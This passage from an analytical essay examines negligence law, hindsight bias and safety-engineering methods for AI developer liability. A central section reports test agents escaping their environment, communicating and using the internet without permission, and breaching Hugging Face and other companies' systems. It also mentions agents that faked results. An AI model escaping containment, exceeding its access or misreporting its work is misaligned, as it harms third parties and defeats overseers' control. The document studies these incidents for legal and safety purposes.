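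Some countries will miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that the government published it on 27 October. Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but by 4 December its government hadn't sent a bill to parliament. Private parties generally can't sue each other under an EU directive until national law implements it. An Austrian patient might therefore have to rely on the old law for a while, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

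Member states may also differ on the development risk defence. A state can keep an existing law that denies the defence, or pass a new one for specific categories of products if the new law is proportionate and serves a public interest such as health. A state could in principle remove the defence for medical chatbots, which would bring its law close to the rule in *Beshada*.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so people who suffer those harms still depend on other laws, many of which require fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right argued that Europe needs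 less regulation.

### When the duty stays one of fault

A duty to anticipate surprises remains a form of negligence if courts keep to four conditions:

1. The injured person names a precaution, and the court counts its full cost, including any benefits that users would lose.
2. The court compares that cost only with the risks that the precaution would have reduced.
3. The injured person shows that the precaution would probably have prevented the injury.
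4. A developer that took every worthwhile precaution wins, even though it knew that some surprise was possible.

Abungu's proposal can meet these conditions because it leaves reasonable care as a defence. He cites Goldberg and Zipursky's view that many rulings of no duty are better understood as cases where the defendant owed a duty but didn't breach it. On that view, a court can recognize a very broad duty and still find for a careful developer.

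The fourth condition is the easiest to lose in practice, especially if the developer has to prove it was not at fault. Ramakrishnan admits that his malfunction doctrine would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability. It would also give injured people less reason to investigate and publicize what went wrong inside the company. He still supports the milder version, partly because people who prove serious carelessness can win punitive damages, which gives them a reason to investigate.

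Whether a presumption of carelessness amounts to strict liability depends on what the developer must prove to rebut it. If the pharmacy developer can win by showing that it was reasonable to test 200 well-chosen questions and run some checks after release, liability still depends on fault. If it must show that no test could have found the dangerous dose, it is in nearly the same position as a manufacturer under the EU directive, and taking care is no longer a defence.

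## How hindsight distorts judgements of what was foreseeable

Even where reasonable care is a defence, a jury judges the developer's care after somebody has been hurt. Nobody sues over an update that did no harm, so courts examine the tests that missed a fault and almost never the equally modest tests that were enough. Jurors also know that harm occurred. The law requires them to ignore this and estimate $P$ in Hand's formula as a careful person would have beforehand, which people find very hard to do.

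### The experiments

Psychologists call this problem *hindsight bias*. In *Hindsight* (1974), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes having people read about a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the background and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate. Four other groups read the same passage with a different ending added for each group, then estimated the chances of the same four outcomes.

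Fischhoff published the full results in 1975, covering this war and three other events. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than people who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they still rated its probability 9.2 points too high. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. People who believed the Gurkhas had won put more weight on how British troops had suffered from heat and cold.

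In Fischhoff's study, knowing the outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds, and the increase was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. This hurts a defendant who argues that the harm was very unlikely. Suppose the foreseeable chance of a serious poisoning was 1 in 3,000. The expected loss was then about $3,300, and the pharmacy developer could reasonably skip its $5,000 test. If the jury doubles the odds, the expected loss becomes about $6,700 and the same decision looks careless. The doubling may not hold for risks this small, though, since the least likely outcome in the study had an average estimate of about 6%.

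Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. They showed 76 Stanford students a slide show with recorded testimony about a city's new drawbridge, in a story similar to the Buffalo flood case. Paying someone to operate the bridge through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some students decided in advance, as members of a planning committee, and the others decided after a flood, as jurors.

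| Students' position | Number of students | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| After a flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| After a flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

In the third group, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the earlier studies that did reduce the bias, people had to state reasons for other outcomes, not just imagine those outcomes.

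Unlike jurors in a full trial, the students didn't discuss the case with one another, and the judge didn't tell them that the plaintiff had to prove it, an instruction that might have helped the city. The gap between the groups also doesn't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate disasters that haven't happened yet. That could well be true of AI, where forecasters gave low chances to results that arrived within a few years. A jury's hindsight might then partly correct developers' complacency, but it would also penalize a developer that had estimated the risk carefully and been unlucky.

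Hindsight also biases professional judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Those who knew what had happened thought the harm more foreseeable than those who didn't, and were more likely to find negligence. But the two groups didn't differ significantly when asked whether harm *in general* had been foreseeable. The researchers warn that the groups may have had different harms in mind. If the result holds up, it is another reason for courts to ask about a broad type of harm, such as bodily injury from bad advice, rather than the particular accident.

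### An accident from 1947

Judges can resist hindsight, especially if they know when a danger was discovered. In October 1947, spinal anaesthetics left two men at an English hospital permanently paralysed from the waist down. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Staff could have prevented the injuries very cheaply by dyeing the phenol dark blue, so any leak would show.

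In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found that neither the hospital nor the anaesthetist had been negligent, because careful anaesthetists in 1947 didn't know that ampoules could crack invisibly. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a textbook had warned of the danger in 1951, and that a hospital that ignored the warning could expect to be found negligent.

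The men's case would have looked strong if the court had considered only the cost of the dye and the severity of the injuries. The textbook helped the judges avoid that mistake by showing when the danger became widely known. In an AI case, the most important knowledge may be inside the developer's company, and the court will have to find out who knew what and when.

### Warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach added to calls for strict liability, and it is also an unusually well-documented case of warnings before an accident. The dates below come from Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and from OpenAI's statements, including *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

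| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw, did or said |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating without permission and using the internet when they weren't allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in a test, and decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| 21 July | The company called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" |
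| 26 August | The company said that, with hindsight, early signals could or should have led to an earlier response |

The last row combines two versions of the same sentence. OpenAI's technical report, which Sabin quotes, says the signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while the company's blog post says they "should have". The blog post's wording comes close to admitting carelessness, whereas the report's means only that an earlier response was possible. However, OpenAI qualified both with "the benefit of hindsight".

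#### Unforeseeable escalation

Anyone who reads the table already knows about the breach, so the alert of 27 June looks like an obvious warning. The staff on call had to judge it without knowing what would follow. Whether they judged it reasonably depends partly on how many similar alerts had been harmless. Suppose stopping a test costs $20,000, a breach costs $10 million, and stopping would prevent it. Stopping is worthwhile only if more than one such alert in 500 would otherwise lead to a breach. Staff had good reason to let the test continue if they had seen thousands of similar alerts end harmlessly, but much less reason if this was the first of its kind.

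The scale of the breach also surprised people who study such behaviour. Ajeya Cotra took part in an outside investigation of the incident, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) she lists five things she was very wrong about when she started, including how many agents were involved. She already knew about the breach by then, so hindsight should have made it less surprising. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), called the testing itself "totally normal".

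#### An ignored precursor

On the other reading, unauthorized access to another company's computers was a foreseeable type of harm, whether or not anyone could have predicted the breach's scale or target. In late May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents use the internet without permission. They could have expected agents to do so again, and some of the agents were being tested on their ability to break into computer systems. In April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) had also reported that a model got out of a restricted environment, although in that case the researchers had told it to try.

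The criticism that depends least on hindsight concerns how the company handled warnings internally. OpenAI says that the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. People pass on warnings because they can't always tell which ones matter, so a court could find it careless not to have passed on even an alert that looked minor. The leaders' ignorance may not help OpenAI much, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

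On breach of duty, this favours the reading that precursors were ignored, but factual causation is harder to prove. After the incident of 5 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing, and the breach still followed. A short pause on 27 June might not have prevented it either. A claimant would have to show that better-informed leaders would have stopped the tests for longer or supervised them more closely.

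OpenAI gives claimants some help with this in its blog post, which reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. Hindsight can affect this kind of evidence too, because a company may have improved its monitoring with the accident in mind. A fairer test would use the system as it was in June.

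Opinions given after the breach are weaker evidence than they appear. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways", but he said so the day after OpenAI disclosed the breach and before the company published the earlier warnings. The decision of 27 June was made without knowledge of the outcome, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was careful, since the people who made it may have been careless.

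Courts may have to choose between these readings. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit sued in California, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI calls that suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). California filed its own suit in November. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of *knowingly* testing its technology without the necessary safeguards. To support such claims, lawyers will need to show what the staff understood in May and June, not just that they saw something that later proved important.

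### Similar incidents at other companies

In July, OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach unprecedented. It later responded to California's lawsuit by saying that the case concerned a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Both statements can be true, because several similar incidents became public only after July.

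Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 test runs. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that Google's models entered three companies' systems in May and that the public learned of it in September. Meta disclosed an incident in August, and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes the company describing what its model did as "similar to previously reported instances with other companies".

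A court that followed *Roe* would ask when people learned of each incident as well as when it happened. The incidents of April and May couldn't have warned OpenAI, because nobody outside the companies involved had heard of them, and Anthropic hadn't noticed its own. They make the breach look less like a freak event, but a court shouldn't use them to raise its estimate of the probability that could have been foreseen in June unless a careful developer could have found similar evidence then.

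Anthropic could argue that the problem was new in April, before any of these disclosures. But the evidence was in its own records, and it identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review in July, though by then it knew what to look for. Anthropic says that checking the test environment's internet access beforehand, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Rather than judging Anthropic by how quickly its later search succeeded, it is better to ask whether a careful developer would have taken both steps in April.

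For an accident in December 2026, a plea that the harm was unforeseeable would almost certainly fail, because this type of harm has been public knowledge since July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

### Records that hindsight can't change

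Witnesses can't reliably remember what they foresaw. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. An engineer who was slightly uneasy beforehand might honestly testify to having been very worried.

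Dated records would be much better evidence, particularly if they included:

- the harms the developer considered before a test or release, and how likely it thought each one was
- the precautions it rejected, with their expected costs
- the results that would make it stop
- every alert, including false alarms, with the decision and the reason for it

The first two would give a court the developer's own estimates for Hand's formula. The third would let the court compare an alert with a rule written before anyone knew the outcome. Since the breach, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity after a very severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was false. If OpenAI had applied such a rule in June, a court could have asked whether the alert was severe enough and whether staff followed the rule. American courts generally don't accept a safety rule adopted after an accident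 as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so would discourage companies from improving safety.

Records of false alarms would also make a blind test possible. A court could mix the alert of 27 June with 50 others, remove the names and dates, and ask independent specialists which tests they would have stopped. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only what the defendant knew at the time, but say that this can't work in very well-known cases. Mixing the alerts might partly solve that problem, although a specialist could still recognize the famous one.

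A developer might write down low probabilities to protect itself, but a court could check for this by comparing many forecasts with what happened. For example, if a developer rated 100 independent risks at 1% each and those estimates were right, the chance of six or more occurring would be less than 1 in 1,000. A developer that fears a lawsuit may also prefer to write nothing down, which is a harder problem and the same one Ramakrishnan raises about investigating risks.

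Who controls the records also matters. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the outside investigation in which Cotra took part covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined. It therefore didn't examine the warnings of May and June. Several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents. If a developer lodged dated copies of its documents with an independent body as it produced them, nobody would have to rely on such a request after an accident.

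Sometimes the records will show that nobody had thought of the danger. Fischhoff discusses this possibility in the case of Admiral Kimmel, who lost his command after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Kimmel was negligent if he could have seen the attack coming and did nothing. But if it was obvious only afterwards, Fischhoff writes, he could be convicted only of a "rather different crime", failing to be ready for every possible surprise. He may have done the best he could with limited resources. The same may be true of a developer that took the general precautions its resources allowed.

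## How safety engineers deal with hazards nobody has listed

Engineers have long built things that can fail because of unknown unknowns, which are hazards nobody has thought of. In some industries, engineers search for these hazards with methods that make them look beyond the dangers they already have in mind. They also add protection that works even when nobody knows what will go wrong, and the law requires some of this. If the same methods work for AI models, developers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have prepared for a surprise.

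### Searching with guide words

Chemical engineers use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that Haugen and Rausand trace to the chemical company ICI in 1963. A team divides a plant into parts and lists the properties that matter in each one, such as temperature, pressure and flow. It then combines each property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "reverse flow", the team has to consider what would happen if a liquid ran backwards through a pipe, even if nobody had worried about that before. O'Reilly's *Reverse Flow, Other Unforeseen Deviations, and Hazop*, a chapter from a book on plant accidents, describes incidents that began with deviations nobody had spotted during design.

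American chemical plants that handle large quantities of dangerous substances have to search for hazards even if they have never had an accident. The federal rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), requires them to use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) or a similar method and to update the analysis at least every five years. The team must include someone who knows the process and someone who knows the method.

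The pharmacy developer could have applied the same guide words to the assistant's answers about doses.

| Guide word | Possible deviation | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More | The dose is too high | Overdose |
| Part of | The answer gives a single dose but omits the daily maximum | Overdose from repeated doses |
| Other than | The dose is for a different medicine | Overdose or untreated illness |
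| Reverse | The answer recommends a medicine that the customer should avoid | Allergic reaction or dangerous interaction |

The guide word "part of" is especially relevant to an update that shortens answers, because a shorter answer has to leave something out. A team that had never heard of emergent misalignment could have identified the risk of an overdose this way in an afternoon. The case for excusing the developer was partly that nothing about the update pointed to doses, but a guide-word search doesn't need such a clue.

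HAZOP does need a list of things to search. A plant with 50 parts, five properties for each part and seven guide words has 1,750 combinations, which are tedious but possible to check. But nobody can divide everything people might ask a general-purpose chatbot into 50 parts. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results may be questionable when a study's boundary is too vast or poorly defined. HAZOP also assumes that problems arise only as deviations from the intended design, according to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). The makers of a general-purpose model have no detailed design for each answer, so a team often can't say what would count as a deviation.

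### Looking for unsafe actions

Systems can also cause harm when every component works as its designers intended. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, looks for dangers in how the components interact. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Identify the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
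2. Map who or what controls each part of the system.
3. For each control action, consider whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could make each unsafe action happen.

For the action "recommend a dose", the third stage would lead the pharmacy developer to consider the case where the assistant recommends a dose before finding out what other medicines the customer takes. An assistant trained to be brief might well do that.

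*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted version of STPA to an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In the paper's example, the user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends a colleague an email that reveals the reason, although the calendar and email tools both worked normally. The researchers list what each person values, such as privacy, and work backwards to the behaviour that could damage it, so an analyst can find the danger without predicting exactly how the agent will go wrong.

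They then turn the danger into a rule that no email may contain information private to someone other than its recipient. They want separate software to enforce the rule by checking every action before the agent takes it. When they tested a simplified mathematical model of the system, the rule prevented the leaks and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is promising for a small system, but they hadn't yet built the software for a real agent, and it would depend on private information being labeled correctly. They chose an agent with one job because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

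Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried STPA on a larger product, a text-to-image system for artists. They also used *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which engineers consider how each step of a process could fail. With the two methods, they found more than 50 possible hazards and failures, including some they hadn't seen reported before. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove newly coined English words, and the model would then learn less about the social groups that coined them.

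Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops beforehand. At $100 an hour, all six would cost at most $7,200. That makes $B$ in Hand's formula quite small for a company with a product that could injure people. However, the researchers couldn't tell how many hazards they had missed, and they say the results depend heavily on how the analyst defines the system. They also struggled to break the image model itself into parts they could analyse.

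That last problem matters less in the pharmacy case than it may seem. Using STPA, the developer wouldn't have learned that fine-tuning could change the doses, but would have put "recommends a dangerous dose" on the list, which is enough reason to test for it.

There is less evidence on how many accidents STPA prevents. Mylius finds that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and cites a pilot in which Google used it to study the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google already knew about those incidents, so hindsight may have made the method look more effective than it was.

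Developers could also use language models to help search for hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and includes the tool's language model and the on-call engineer among the parts that could cause harm. This precaution is sensible because a model may miss the same dangers as the system it is helping to check.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The car safety standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without any broken part, as when a working camera fails to interpret an unusual scene. It sorts driving scenarios into four classes, illustrated here with a system that brakes for pedestrians.

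| | Safe | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested for a pedestrian carrying a mirror, but the car would brake | Nobody has tested for a pedestrian in a bulky costume, and the car wouldn't brake |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standard as original because it explicitly covers scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. Engineers assess the known dangers one by one. For the unknown ones, they test the car in many situations until they have statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this process to a pedestrian braking system that uses machine learning. When testing reveals a new hazardous scenario, the engineers add it to the known ones and can then deal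 with it.

Engineers can't measure how much safer a car has become by counting the scenarios they have moved. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of each class represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Fixing one common scenario can prevent more accidents than fixing a thousand that almost never happen. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

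This approach depends on an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers can sample driving from those conditions and use the results to estimate the risk from hazards they haven't seen. A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary. Its users can type anything and keep finding new uses for it, so last month's conversations may not represent next month's. The pharmacy developer could set a boundary by limiting the assistant to medicines the chain sells, then test it on a sample of real customers' questions.

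### Safety cases and field indicators

Another standard, UL 4600, covers fully autonomous vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organization, published it in April 2020. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard concerns the quality of a company's safety argument and doesn't prescribe the technology or the tests. The company writes a *safety case*, with specific claims about the vehicle and evidence for each. In a presentation on automated vehicles, Koopman (2021) uses the claim "System avoids pedestrians". To support it, the company might have to show that the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't.

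The company also chooses safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims remain true on the road. These help with unlisted hazards because they can show that something is wrong before anyone knows the cause. The pharmacy developer might claim that fewer than one in 10,000 dosing answers is dangerous and pay a pharmacist to check a large sample after every update. If the rate of dangerous answers exceeded that limit, the developer could restore the old version before investigating.

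This method transfers well to AI models, provided the claims are specific enough to measure. "The assistant is safe" is too vague. Indicators also miss dangers that no claim covers. The stock-ordering assistant that broke into a supplier's computers would have passed every check on its dosing answers. The developer would have noticed the break-in only if it had also claimed that the assistant connects to nothing except the ordering page, and had monitored the assistant's connections.

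### Protection that doesn't need a list

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles of safety engineering and sorted them into four categories. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, looked for an equivalent of each category in machine learning.

| Category | Example from engineering | Suggested equivalent in machine learning |
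| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use a model that people can interpret |
| Safety reserves | Build a bridge for twice the expected load | Choose a model that copes with the worst of the conditions it might meet |
| Safe failure | Fit a handle that stops the train if the driver falls asleep | Let the model decline to answer and pass the question to a person |
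| Procedural safeguards | Train and audit the staff | Design clear software and publish the data |

The suggestion for inherently safe design doesn't work for a chatbot, because nobody can build a capable one that people can fully interpret. But a developer can still remove a dangerous function. For example, the pharmacy assistant could answer questions about doses by showing the official leaflet instead of writing its own answer.

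Interest in methods for handling unlisted hazards is growing because the usual way of calculating risk requires a full list of hazards. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that nobody can make such a list for a system built on a language model, and recommend choosing from more than 100 strategies used in other fields. They cite an earlier trial in which reviewers considered these strategies for a system that sometimes invented facts. The reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. The reviewers' opinions don't show that the system became more accurate.

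#### Margins

An engineer who uses a safety factor of two designs a bridge to carry twice the greatest load it should ever face. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) lists five things that such factors allow for, including mistakes in the design and "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". The extra strength helps whether the problem is a heavier lorry, weaker steel or something the engineer has never heard of. People can therefore take a precaution against a risk they haven't identified.

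But Hansson also says that engineers typically choose each safety factor to protect against a particular kind of failure, such as metal fatigue. Making a bridge twice as strong does not stop people from falling off it. In legal terms, a safety margin mostly protects against types of harm that engineers have foreseen, even if the harm comes about in a manner they did not foresee.

Margins are hard to apply to AI models because no physical law fixes them. Engineers can measure a load in tonnes and know roughly when steel will bend, but nobody can measure whether a model is twice as careful as it needs to be. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a mathematical substitute, which is to choose the model $h$ that minimizes

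$$\max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the conditions the model might meet, $R(h,\theta)$ is the model's average error in those conditions, weighted by how much each error matters, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest such error a developer could have achieved by knowing the conditions in advance. The chosen model is never much worse than the best possible one within the specified range of conditions. But somebody has to specify that range first, and the formula doesn't protect against conditions outside it.

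A developer can use an ordinary safety margin when the output is a number or an action with a clear limit. If the safe maximum for a painkiller is 4,000 milligrams a day, a simple program could block any answer that recommends more than 3,000 and send the customer to the pharmacist. That would prevent most overdoses of the painkiller, whatever had gone wrong inside the model. It wouldn't catch a normal dose of the wrong medicine, and some customers who could safely take more would have to wait. Developers can similarly limit how much money an agent spends or how many files it deletes, but they can't set a numerical limit to prevent bad advice about a marriage.

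#### Layers

Nuclear engineers use several barriers in case one of them fails. Hansson describes the Swedish plan for burying nuclear waste deep in rock, in copper canisters surrounded by clay. If a canister leaks for a reason nobody included in the calculations, the clay and rock should still hold the waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise expects layered defences to make up for incomplete knowledge of how accidents begin and develop.

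Layers of protection are much less useful if they fail together. Suppose a dangerous answer has to pass three checks, and each check misses one in ten. If the checks fail independently, only one dangerous answer in 1,000 gets through. But if one in 20 contains a mistake that all three checks always miss, about one in 20 gets through, even though each check still catches nine out of ten.

This is a serious problem when developers use one language model to check another, particularly if both learned from similar data. Doshi and colleagues note that a model checking the calendar agent's emails might not realize from an appointment's title that it was private. The agent could easily make the same mistake. *Safety Concept Evaluation with Failure Tolerance Analysis* (2025), a report from Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, says that duplicate safety systems become effective through separation and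 diversity. For the pharmacy assistant, that means combining different kinds of check that fine-tuning the model can't change, such as a table of maximum doses and a human pharmacist.

Extra layers of protection can look wasteful in a cost calculation. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. The calculated risk of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation might be wrong.

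This can be reconciled with Hand's formula. Suppose the shipbuilder puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 10 million. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the original estimate. The cost of saving a life then falls to about $10 million. Hansson doubts that anyone can properly estimate the chance of such a mistake, but a rough estimate is better than zero, which is what the shipbuilder used. A court could similarly expect an AI developer to allow for errors in its estimate of $P$, especially since experts have been so wrong about AI before.

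#### Safe failure

A system fails safely if it does no harm when it stops working properly. In machine learning, developers often have a model pass a case to a person when the model's confidence in its answer is low. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that confidence is a poor guide for unusual cases, because the training data may have included few or no similar examples. They recommend always sending those cases to a person.

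The same weakness makes the model's confidence a poor safeguard against emergent faults. If fine-tuning has changed the doses the pharmacy assistant recommends, the assistant may give a wrong one with complete confidence. The developer should therefore use something outside the model, such as the dose limit, to decide when a pharmacist takes over. With this change, the principle of safe failure applies to AI, at least where someone has time to step in. An agent that can do serious damage within seconds needs an automatic stop instead.

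### Watching for surprises after release

Drug companies test a new medicine on far fewer people than will eventually take it. The FDA, America's drug regulator, says some rare or delayed effects don't show up in these tests, so companies have to keep monitoring the medicine after its approval.

Under the American rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a company must report any event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning about it. Most other events can wait for a periodic report. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of a patient's liver tissue is unexpected. An adverse event counts whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. The company can therefore use the list of known side effects to recognize unknown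 ones, and report them without having to explain them.

Under the rule, a report also isn't necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. A similar provision for AI might ease Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, though an injured person's lawyer could still use a report to work out where to look for evidence.

Surveillance works without a list of hazards, but AI models change much faster than drugs. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant gives ten dangerous answers a month and customers report one in ten, so the developer receives about one report a month. If the developer updates the assistant every week, the version that caused the harm might be four versions old by the time the report arrives. The developer would have to record which version gave each answer and check whether the current one still has the fault.

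Chemical plants handle change better. The federal process safety rule requires a plant to consider how a modification will affect safety and health *before* making it. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which is one that meets the design specification. Under the same rule, the pharmacy developer would have had to consider safety before releasing the model with shorter answers. Meeting the specified answer length would be a poor argument for calling the new model a replacement in kind, since a proper specification for a medical assistant would also include safe doses. The practice transfers to fine-tuning almost unchanged, and it adds little work when an update turns out to be harmless.

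A company can fill in the forms without looking for hazards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, even as the industry formally complied with requirements. A developer that wanted to avoid bad news could do the same with a HAZOP study or a safety case.

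### Which methods carry over

Kierans and colleagues describe three views on borrowing safety methods from older industries. Some people think AI developers can adopt existing controls with minor changes. Others think methods such as STPA find hazards but need continuous monitoring after release. A third group would match each method to the harm it handles best. The evidence, including Kierans and colleagues' own case studies, favours this third approach, though much depends on how many jobs the model has to do.

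| Method | Assistant with one job | General-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAZOP | Transfers | Fails for the model as a whole, but can work for one use at a time |
| STPA | Transfers | Works for the tools and people around the model, much less for its inner workings |
| ISO 21448 | Needs a clear limit on what users can ask | Fails as proof that the remaining risk is low |
| UL 4600 | Transfers | Needs separate, measurable claims for each important use |
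| Margins | Need a measurable limit, such as a maximum dose | Fail for most advice, but can limit an agent's actions |
| Layers | Need different kinds of check | Need the same, but human checks are harder to provide |
| Safe failure | Needs a trigger outside the model | Needs the same, plus an automatic stop for fast agents |
| Drug-style surveillance | Needs a record of each version | Needs the same, but harm is harder to notice and trace |

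A company that sells one model for every purpose therefore gives up some of the best ways to search for hazards. That choice may be reasonable because a general-purpose model is so useful, but it makes the company depend more on layered safeguards, limits on the model's actions, and surveillance.

These methods also give injured people better evidence of what a careful developer would have done. In the case of the stock-ordering assistant, a safety engineer could testify that designers normally start by removing unnecessary dangers, such as connections the assistant doesn't need, and that the developer could have done this without foreseeing a break-in.

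## Estimating how often surprises will come

A dose limit or a pharmacist's check can protect customers from faults that nobody has listed. But to decide how much to spend on such precautions, a developer needs a rough idea of how often unlisted faults will appear. Statisticians can estimate that rate from a record of past surprises without predicting what any future one will be.

### Behaviours seen only once

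Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the best-known method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of observations so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose the pharmacy developer runs 500 test sessions on its updated assistant, and 12 unexpected behaviours each appear in only one session. The chance that the next session will show a new unexpected behaviour is about 12/500, or 2.4%.

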